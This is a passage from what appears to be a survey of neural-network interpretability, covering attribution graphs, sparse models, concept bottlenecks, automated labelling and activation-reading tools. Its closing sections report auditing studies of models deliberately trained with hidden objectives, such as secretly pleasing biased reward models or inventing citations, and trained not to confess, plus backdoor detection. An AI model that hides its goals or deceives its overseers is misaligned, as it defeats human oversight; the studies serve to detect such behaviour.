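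Each graph also explains only one answer to one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no item active in all of them. So a tester can't assume that a mechanism found on one prompt will look the same on another, even if the answer doesn't change. The weights between items don't depend on the prompt, so studying them might give a more general account. But items that are never active together can have large weights between them, which makes most of these connections hard to interpret.

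### Automating the work

Labelling and grouping the items in one graph can take a researcher one or two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave this job to GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. The model describes each item using texts that activate it, then sorts the descriptions into groups. Annotating a graph with 40–80 items costs about 5 cents, and one with about 585 costs about 60 cents.

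In a test on graphs from Gemma-2-2B for 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the method found a group for the intermediate place, such as Texas, in 97. It missed relevant items in two of the others, and the pruned graph for the third contained none. Suppressing the groups made the right answer less likely and strengthening them made it more likely, including on questions the model had initially got wrong.

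The test was fairly easy, because the researchers knew what the intermediate step should be. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure people had already found. The procedure groups items by what they respond to, not by what they do in the graph, because it ignores where they occur and how they are connected. When Patel and colleagues ran it on 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, another language model chose ten graphs for them to look at, and they found two interesting. In one, items for rivers were active before the model being studied completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The prompt hadn't mentioned water, but the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River".

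*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups components by what they do. For each component, it calculates how much each word of the prompt contributes to the component's activation and how much the component contributes to each possible answer. A program groups components for which both sets of numbers are similar, and language models then describe the groups. A description's score depends on how well another model can use it to predict those numbers.

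When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered questions about state capitals, the automatic descriptions predicted the effects on the answers better than the human ones did, with an average correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.65. For the effects of the prompt, both averaged about 0.78. Some descriptions were poor despite these averages. For the "say Austin" group, the correlation with the effects of the prompt was 0.44 for the automatic description and 0.67 for the human one.

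Arora and colleagues also built their graphs without a transcoder, using the model's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons worked clearly worse than transcoders, but they had selected neurons only by how active they were. Arora and colleagues instead selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, and they cite earlier work in which circuits of neurons were about as sparse as circuits of autoencoder items. If neurons work well enough, the graph doesn't need a separately trained imitation of the MLP layers, though it still relies on a simplified version of the model's calculations.

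Known circuits are a risky test for automated tools, because a language model's training data may include descriptions of them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the GPT-2 small circuit and lists attention heads by number. The answer cites published work but wrongly credits it to Anthropic. Even a correct answer such as this doesn't show that a model could discover a circuit nobody has described.

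Other researchers are improving the substitute. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets a transcoder distribute a fixed number of active items across layers as needed. Over 100 prompts, this raised by 0.04 the share of influence that runs from the prompt to the answer without passing through error nodes, compared with a fixed number per layer. However, a transcoder can score higher on this measure by having more active items, which offer more paths. For this reason, the transcoder with the worst reconstruction of the four compared came second.

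Researchers have also used the method on other kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a version of Gemma that accepts images, though human experts still work out the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to image generators. In one of them, changing items chosen from the graph still destroyed the object in the picture about a third of the time. Researchers can try the method on open models with *circuit-tracer*, a free PyPI package that builds and displays graphs and runs interventions.

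Attention remains the largest gap. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) includes it by splitting the model's weights, including the query and key matrices, into simpler pieces and building graphs from those. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead retrains a model to use far fewer attention connections. In a prompt about the opposite of "large", five pairs of queries and keys accounted for 80% of the direct influence of the "large" items on the answer "small". With so few pairs, the researchers could trace which items had shaped each query and key, and so why the model attended where it did. But their graph describes the retrained model, and the original may have reached the same answer differently.

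## Training networks whose internals are easier to read

Most of the methods described so far take a trained network as it is. A developer can instead constrain training so that the resulting network is easier to read. One way is to limit the number of connections in the network. Another is to require one layer to output values for concepts that people have named in advance.

### Setting most weights to zero

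In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from every dimension of the residual stream. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers with far fewer connections to predict Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

Training works as usual, except that after each adjustment a program keeps only the weights that are largest in magnitude in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A weight can return if a later adjustment makes it large enough. The share of nonzero weights starts at 100% and falls gradually, usually over the first half of training. Spreading one concept across many dimensions of the stream is less useful when a neuron can read from only a few of them.

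Gao and colleagues compared sparse and dense models on 20 small tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they used a pruning algorithm to search for the smallest set of nodes, called a circuit, that could still do the task with all other nodes frozen at their average activation. A node is a neuron or a single number that a layer reads or writes. The circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit's nodes badly damaged performance, so those nodes were necessary for the task.

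One task was to close quoted text with the same quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for either kind of mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it raises the score of the matching mark.

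Gao and colleagues used a circuit for closing Python lists to predict an error in the model's output. Each list ends with a square bracket, so a list inside another list needs two closing brackets. The model estimates the nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, less than a single bracket in 10. The researchers therefore expected the model to close a long nested list as if it were flat. It did, even without pruning, and so did dense models of similar ability.

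Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, and chose those three because they looked simple. The main drawback, however, is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros do little to speed them up. With a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the method to produce a model that competes with the best dense ones.

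### When pruning finds the wrong circuit

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and also found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the pruning program could produce circuits that the full model did not use. Drori gave it a nonsense task, in which the next word should be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. It found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

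In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". It could do this by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Drori pruned the model using only sentences with one man and one woman, where both rules give the same answer. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it must mostly have used the first name. Many of the pruned circuits were nearly always wrong on these sentences, so anyone relying on them would usually have mispredicted the full model's answer.

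A commenter on Drori's post suggests that this happens because a program with so many nodes to choose from can remove a set whose effects cancel out in just the way that gives the right answer. Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training. He concedes that his circuits may have been less faithful because he replaced removed activations with zero rather than with averages. He recommends repeating the comparison of circuit sizes with a better pruning method.

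### Describing one weight at a time

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, though the same weight may do other things elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether one short description of a weight could hold for all the kinds of text in a model's training data. They sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of four models and put each through three steps:

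1. Set the weight to zero, run the model on a body of text and record where its predictions change most.
2. Show those places to a language model, which writes 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. One such rule is that the current token is "import" or "from".
3. Score the rules, keep the best one and score it again on text that the language model has not seen.

Removing a weight everywhere increases the loss. If a rule is right, restoring the weight only where the rule holds should undo nearly all of the increase, and restoring it only where the rule does not hold should undo almost none. "Recovery" is the share undone in the first case, and "inverse" is the share undone in the second:

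score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

A recovery of 90% and an inverse of 10% give a score of 0.9. A rule that held at a random half of all positions would score about 0.5, below the pass mark of 0.75. The researchers rejected any rule that held at more than half the positions, because a rule that held everywhere would score 1 without describing anything.

| Model | Weights that passed on one new sample of text | Weights that passed reliably on ten |
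|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

In their abstract, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim give a share of 12–31% for sparse models, which matches neither column. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference listing with a very similar abstract, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the first column. The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because they have the same architecture. A weight in the sparse model was about six times as likely to pass the stricter test as a weight in the dense one.

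Using a different language model to write the rules changed the percentages by up to about 30 points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The rules can describe only nearby tokens, so some of the weights that failed may have a simple role that these rules can't express. For example, one weight in the quotation-mark circuit scored −0.98 when rules could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could also use the previous eight.

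A rule that passes describes when a weight matters, but not what it computes, though it can still add detail to a neuron's label. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model appeared simply to detect numbers, but its incoming weights had separate rules for numbers with one, two and three digits.

### Naming the intermediate steps in advance

With weight sparsity, researchers still have to work out what each node stands for. In a concept bottleneck model, the developer decides this before training. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one that grades arthritis in knee x-rays. The first part of the network turns the x-ray *x* into estimates ĉ of ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second part receives only these estimates and turns them into a grade ŷ. The training data include the correct value of every concept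 as well as the correct grade, and training reduces the errors in both:

loss = L(ŷ, y) + λ · Σⱼ L(ĉⱼ, cⱼ)

The first term is the error in the grade and the second is the total error in the concepts. A larger λ puts more weight on getting the concepts right. Training both parts together on this loss is called joint training. In sequential training, the developer trains the first part on the concepts alone, then trains the second part on the first part's estimates. In independent training, the second part learns from the correct concepts instead.

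Koh and colleagues also built models that identified 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

| Model | Typical error in x-ray grade (scale of 0–3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck therefore reduced accuracy on birds but not on x-rays. The x-rays were a favourable case because radiologists use the same ten concepts to decide the grade. The bottleneck model also estimated concepts more accurately than probes trained on the standard model, with an error rate of about 3% instead of 9% on the bird attributes.

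### Correcting a concept

A person can overrule a concept while the model is in use. Suppose the second part of a simplified x-ray model computes

grade = 1 × spurs + 2 × narrowing

and the first part estimates 0.9 for spurs and 0.4 for narrowing, so the grade is 1.7. A radiologist who sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image can set that concept to 0, and the grade falls to 0.8. With a probe on an ordinary network, the radiologist could read the concept but would have no straightforward way to change it alone.

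Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by substituting the values recorded in the dataset. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. When they corrected all ten, the independently trained model did best, presumably because its second part had learned from correct values. These tests assume that the person is right and has time to check. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which proposes artificial benchmarks for these models, therefore limits how many concepts a person may correct per case.

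Corrections can also make the answer worse. Koh and colleagues trained one x-ray model with a λ of 0.01, which gave the concepts little priority in training. Replacing the model's concept estimates with the correct values slightly increased the error in the grade. The second part had evidently learned to use the estimates as something other than measures of the named concepts.

### Information that leaks through the bottleneck

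This problem is called leakage. It can occur because the first part usually gives the second part a number, such as 0.9 or 0.6, rather than a yes or no. Both numbers mean "probably a bone spur", but joint training could lead the first part to output 0.9 when a spur accompanies severe arthritis and 0.6 when the arthritis is mild. The reader would see a bone spur in both cases, while the second part would use the difference to set the grade.

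*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) discusses an example in which a model classifies handwritten digits as odd or even using a bottleneck of only two concepts. If the concepts were "this is a 3" and "this is a 4", yes-or-no answers would show whether the digit was odd or even only for 3s and 4s. The model would have to guess for the other eight digits, so it would be right about 60% of the time. With numerical estimates instead, a model can do much better than its concepts should allow, because the estimates preserve some of the image's structure.

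*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes leaked information about the answer from leaked information about other concepts. An estimate leaks information about the answer if

I(ĉⱼ; y) > I(cⱼ; y)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Accurate concepts are not enough to rule this out. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a practical test, which is to train one simple classifier to predict the answer from the correct concepts and another to predict it from the model's estimates. If the second does better, the estimates contain something extra.

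Rounding every estimate to 0 or 1 before the second part receives it prevents this kind of leakage, but it also discards any useful information that the list of concepts doesn't cover. Developers can add a route around the bottleneck to carry that information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that removing such a route can substantially reduce performance. But if the route stays, correcting a concept may not have its full effect, because the same information can still reach the answer through the route.

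*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined which parts of the input affected the models' concept estimates and found that these parts did not correspond to anything meaningful. A model might, for instance, estimate a bird's wing colour from something other than its wing.

### Concept bottlenecks in language models

Listing the concepts a language model needs is much harder. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) extended concept bottlenecks to large text-classification datasets and text generation, and reported the same accuracy as an equivalent model without a bottleneck.

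Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model with 8 billion parameters and a concept layer just before its output. According to Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a program extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. Another model then labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with them. Since no list could cover everything, the layer also has unnamed concepts and a remainder. The score of each possible output token is a plain sum:

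score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

If a concept such as "sports" contributes 2 points to a token's score of 5, removing that contribution leaves 3. Users can suppress or strengthen a concept by changing its contribution, without retraining the model.

The sum is exact, but it explains only the last step. The concept layer holds about 4% of the parameters, and the transformer below it, which determines how strong each concept is, is as hard to read as any other transformer. Guide Labs does not claim that people can understand the whole model. It also acknowledges that a "sports" concept might carry hidden information about gender, which would make the label incomplete even though the sum is still exact.

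Guide Labs reports that the model's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In its experiments, the penalty for adding concepts did not grow with scale, and scores on its interpretability measures improved. These are the developer's own results and measures.

### Choosing before training

A concept bottleneck suits a system whose intermediate steps people can name. A system that identifies vehicles in photographs, for example, might use concepts such as wheels, tracks and a turret. Testers could then check the model's estimate for each concept against the photograph, and operators could correct it. The developer would need labels for all these parts in the training images, and testers would have to check each trained version for leakage. Good concepts can offset some of the labelling work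 by reducing the amount of training data needed. Koh and colleagues' sequential x-ray model matched the standard one with only about a quarter of the data.

Weight sparsity doesn't require such a list, so it can be used when nobody knows how to divide up the task. It currently takes so much computation that it is limited to small networks. Gao and colleagues have tried to reduce this limitation by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change back, which made the dense model much more likely to close with a single mark. A second test, on when a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. If the method works on important behaviours, a developer could keep the faster dense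 model in use and study it through the sparse one, though the match between the two would also need testing.

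## Describing the parts in words and checking the descriptions

Researchers have to work out what each part of a network does, however they divide it. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about each part's role, and testing it. If the test fails, either the hypothesis or the division may be wrong. A dictionary with millions of items is too large for people to label, so researchers usually have language models write the descriptions and do much of the checking.

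### How a language model labels a component

OpenAI's 2023 study of the neurons in GPT-2 XL set the pattern. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied it to dictionary items as follows:

1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text, record the item's activation on every token, and rescale the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
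2. Pick the 20 fragments with the strongest activations and show five of them, with the numbers, to GPT-4, which proposes a description of when the item is active.
3. Give only the description to another model, GPT-3.5, along with ten fragments that GPT-4 has not seen. Five activate the item strongly and five are random. GPT-3.5 predicts a number for every token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

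The correlation is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and about 0 if they are unrelated. A vague or mistaken description should lead to poor predictions, because GPT-3.5 isn't given the real activations.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) uses two other tests that require a simpler judgement. In "detection", a model decides whether a passage contains a token that would activate the component. In "fuzzing", it decides whether marked tokens fit the description.

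*Sparse Transformer* used a yes-or-no test to compare its sparse neurons with ordinary ones. For each of 100 neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description and used it to classify 20 new texts, ten that activated the neuron and ten that did not, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4o-mini was right 86.6% of the time for the sparse neurons and 56.5% for those of a small ordinary model. Its accuracy was 66.7% for an ordinary model with as many neurons as the sparse one, so most of the gain came from sparsity rather than size.

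### A description scored on 100 passages

Suppose a component is active in 20 of 100 passages, and those 20 mention rivers, lakes, canals or floods. A language model describes the component as responding to rivers. Ten of the 100 passages mention a river, and the component is active in nine of them. The description's precision, the share of its predictions of activity that are correct, is 9/10. Its recall, the share of the active passages that it predicts, is only 9/20. The table compares this description with a much broader one and with one that predicts no activity.

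| Description | Passages predicted | Of these, active | Precision | Recall | Passages judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 10 | 9 | 90% | 45% | 88% |
| Geography | 50 | 19 | 38% | 95% | 68% |
| Never active | 0 | 0 | – | 0% | 80% |

In the last column, "rivers" scores best and "geography" scores worse than predicting nothing. But on a test with equal numbers of active and silent passages, like the one in *Sparse Transformer*, "geography" would score higher, averaging 78% against 72% for "rivers".

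Neither test reflects how rarely most components are active in ordinary text. If only 1 passage in 1,000 activated this component and the error rates stayed the same, 10 out of 10,000 passages would activate it. "Rivers" would correctly predict four or five of these and wrongly predict about 125 others, so its precision would fall from 90% to less than 4%.

If the component were used to detect rivers, it would catch nine of the ten river passages, but 11 of its 20 detections would be false alarms.

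### Changing the component

A description of when a component is active may leave out what the component does. For example, one neuron is active after questions about passwords and questions about the Gospels, and in both cases it promotes the name "John". Finding a component's effect requires an intervention.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) explains that OpenAI's study compared its correlation scores with a causal check called "ablation scoring", which sets a neuron to a chosen value and measures the effect on the model's output. If the value predicted from the description has the same effect as the real one, the description has captured what matters about the neuron's activity. Ablation scoring takes a lot of computation, and OpenAI found the correlation to be a reasonable substitute. But a description can pass ablation scoring even if nobody knows what the neuron does to the output,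 because the later layers still respond to the neuron as usual.

To test a claim about a neuron's effect, a researcher has to state the expected change in the output before intervening on the neuron. Comparing the result with that of an equally large change in a random direction also helps, because almost any large disturbance will alter what a model writes.

An intervention can produce the right activations without producing the right output. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) gave models ethical dilemmas and tried to reproduce the effect of a changed prompt by editing activations instead. Edits trained to match the new activations matched them better than edits trained to match the new output. But in one model, the activation-trained edits recovered only 20.4% of the change in the output, compared with 47.8% for the output-trained edits. In a second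 model, the activation-trained edits could leave the output further from the target than no edit at all.

### How a good score can mislead

A label can be right for one dataset and wrong for another, like the "living room" label that failed on French text. Researchers can reasonably handle this by stating the label's scope, but a tester then needs to test the label again on the kind of text the system will process in use.

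Some scores use no new text. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), a model predicted activations on the same passages it had used to write the description, so a description that fit only those passages could still score well. Even with new text, the scoring model may pick up patterns in how researchers chose the passages. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* checks for this by training the same scorer with the description left blank, so that only an improvement over the blank version is evidence for the description.

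Labels based on the strongest activations can also be too narrow. In the procedure above, GPT-4 receives five fragments from the top 20 out of 50,000. If the strongest activations of the water component all came from floods, GPT-4 would probably label it a flood detector. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) cites experiments in which such explanations were fragile and easy to manipulate, and others in which researchers made feature visualisations misleading. Manipulation is a particular concern if a tester has to rely on a network whose supplier would prefer a harmless label. The paper proposes explaining the whole range of activations, in the hope of making manipulation harder. *Curve Detectors* also examined the whole range.

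Heap and colleagues found high scores on untrained networks, so a good score alone is not evidence of something the network learned, although the description can still be true. They recommend routine comparisons with randomised networks and measures of how abstract an item is. *Jumping Ahead* had already compared its scores with those of an autoencoder with random weights.

The hardest problem to rule out is that several descriptions may pass the same test. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* examined 49 dictionary items for which the website Neuronpedia had 105 explanations, at least two for each. Some may be paraphrases, but others could be incompatible. For example, if every river in a test set has a name, "rivers" and "named places" can get the same score, although they make different predictions for "the river was cold" and "she moved to Leeds". Researchers can test cases where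 the competing descriptions' predictions differ, which is also how they can tell the Clock from the Pizza, but this works only for descriptions that somebody has thought of.

Two descriptions of a neuron can both be true at different levels of detail, as "cats and cars" and "V shapes" may be for the neuron in InceptionV1. For a tester, having two descriptions is harmless only if they lead to the same predictions. Scores from different studies are also hard to compare, since *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) argues that most of the variation in scores comes from choices in the labelling and scoring procedure.

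### Models that describe activations in prose

Newer methods train a language model to read activations directly. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) inserted a model's saved activations into a specially trained copy of the model, called the oracle, and asked the oracle questions such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The oracle had trained on about a million examples with known answers. These were questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no classifications, and requests to predict nearby text.

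The oracle was tested on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets, so the right answers were known. Some of these models hinted at a word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, and the best earlier interpretability method named it 4% of the time. On models that followed a hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that used only prompts did better than the oracle.

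*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained a model to describe individual dictionary items. It scored the descriptions by how well they predicted the items' activations, so the cautions about automated labels apply here too.

Natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, don't need known answers. In Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, one copy of a model turns an activation vector *h* into a paragraph of English, and a second copy turns the paragraph back into a vector ĥ. Training reduces the error:

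loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructions accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the activations of three Claude models.

This loss doesn't require the paragraph to be readable or true. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on ordinary summaries, and penalised the first copy for drifting too far from fluent text. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the paragraphs, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning.

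The paragraphs still contained many false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. These checks covered only claims about the text, and nobody can check claims about what the model was "thinking" by reading the text.

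*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) points out that the training can give incompatible descriptions the same reward, because the second copy has to give a single best guess. Suppose one description fits activations of 1 and −1 equally often, while another fits only 0. The best guess is 0 for both, so they earn the same reward. The paper proposes scoring a description by the whole range of activations compatible with it, and reports that this slows the growth of unsupported claims.

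Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran causal tests. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and edited the rest of the description to match. They then converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the intervention worked only about half the time.

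That edit might simply have promoted the word "mouse". In a second test, the user asked for an odd number but the system's instructions rewarded even ones, and Claude nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, and worked better than a random direction. This is better evidence that the description was right, because the edit did not mention the new answer.

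### What the prose adds to the transcript

A language model that describes activations may be guessing from general knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested two earlier methods and found that neither did better than a model without access to the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a model given the full text would probably do well on their main tests too.

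Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that a model has but does not report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or an essayist's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text, so the descriptions contained information missing from its answers based on the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, which leaves less for an NLA to add.

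With longer training, reconstruction kept improving, but the NLAs got worse at revealing a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer. Rewarding true claims near the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout made them vague.

A tester would also want to know what causes a behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested for the causes of ordinary mistakes and oddities instead of implanted secrets. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. After the researchers renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30.

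Researchers gave another model the original transcript, asked it whether a given edit would change the behaviour, and scored its answers against the results of making the edits. The model predicted no better with access to activation oracles, NLAs or labelled dictionary items than with the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually included both the edited concept and the behaviour, but the NLA outputs contained an explicit claim that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

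The same kinds of tools had helped people find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models. The new test also did not let the predicting model change activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment itself. The test therefore shows a limit of reading activations, but not of every use of these tools.

A description's omission of a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent from the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept's presence in the activations and an oracle's ability to put it into words. Bazzani and Mossing found that, for six secret words, an NLA did better with activations from an earlier layer than with activations from the layer it was trained on.

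### Reading the weights as text

All these methods need the network to run on some input. A language model that could read the weights alone might find behaviour that no test input had triggered. According to Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Takehi and colleagues reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could do this with small networks. GPT-6 Astra named the game that a network had learned to play, though the prompt had labelled the network's input channels.

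Ahmed tested a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, on image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. Claude received every weight as text, rounded to three decimals. It had no tools, could not run the network, and was not given the names of the dataset or its classes. Ahmed compared Claude's answers with the true dataset and classes, and checked many of the numbers it quoted against the weights.

| What the network had learned from | Network's accuracy | Claude's answer | Stated confidence |
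|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, photographs of animals and vehicles | 82% | CIFAR-10 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, with the outputs reordered | 82% | CIFAR-10 | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, with the weights scrambled afterwards | 8% | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
| Japanese characters | 98% | MNIST, handwritten digits | 80% |
| Photographs of fast food | 55% | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
| Satellite images | 99.6% | Animal photographs from CIFAR-10 | 70% |

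The second row is the most informative. Claude correctly grouped outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which were the vehicles. But it assumed the classes were in their usual order, so it mistook these outputs for animals and misidentified all nine pairs of classes it interpreted. In the satellite network, it linked a green feature to the correct output, which stood for trees, but called that output "frog".

Claude's arithmetic was often good. It worked out that one network had stopped training after about three updates, because some of the network's running averages, which start at 1 and keep 90% of their value at each update, were near 0.9³ = 0.729. Ahmed concludes that Claude combined such calculations with its memory of famous datasets, and finds no sign that it followed signals through the middle layers.

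The evidence for that conclusion is limited. Most conditions had only one run, and the satellite networks came with a reworded question. Ahmed never asked Claude to calculate an output and relied partly on its own reports of which layers it had read. The study also doesn't refute Takehi and colleagues, who used a different model and different tasks. It may be impossible for any reader to follow 125,000 weights without a calculator.

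*Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) trained a language model to read transformers' weights, supplied as vectors instead of text. The transformers had only about 2,000 parameters. When the model had to imitate a whole MLP block in one pass, its accuracy stalled at 45%, a level it could reach while ignoring the block's weights. It reached 99% on new transformers when it did only the multiplications by weights and ordinary code did the rest.

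They then trained a version of the oracle to recognise harmless oddities in the weights and tested whether it could detect backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular token triggers. They knew which networks had one. On a mixture of four types of backdoor, the oracle's AUC was 0.81. On the standard type, a hand-made statistical detector did better than the oracle, scoring 0.93 to its 0.89. On a fainter type, the oracle scored 0.77 and the detector 0.45, which is worse than guessing. Even in a test with only the standard type, catching 94% of the backdoored networks meant wrongly flagging 20% of the clean ones.

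## What inspection has found in working models

A backdoor in a network of 2,000 parameters is much easier to look for than a fault in a model that people use. To test whether inspection works on large models, researchers plant a fault in one and see whether an auditor who hasn't been told about it can find it. An auditor with black-box access can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the activations and weights, which is useful only if they reveal something that questioning the model would not.

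### Four teams and a hidden objective

In a 2025 exercise, Marks and colleagues tested whether teams with black-box or white-box access to a model could discover its hidden objective. Gurnee and colleagues later studied the same model, which they describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Its training had taught it that the systems scoring its answers had a fixed set of biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and that it should satisfy these biases without telling the user.

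*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Four teams are too few to measure how much white-box access helps, and the same people can't repeat the search once they know the answer. The paper also cites an exercise in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

### Repeating the search with an AI agent

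Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as needed. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations and through documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stricter method. This produced 56 models.

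The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another language model checked whether any of them was right. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each tool.

| Extra tool | Type | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |
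| Many prompts for the model to write the user's messages | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Many replies with the opening words supplied | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

For the three best tools, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, often because the agent barely used them.

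White-box tools helped with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The tools raised the success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stricter training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stricter training, no tool of either type improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

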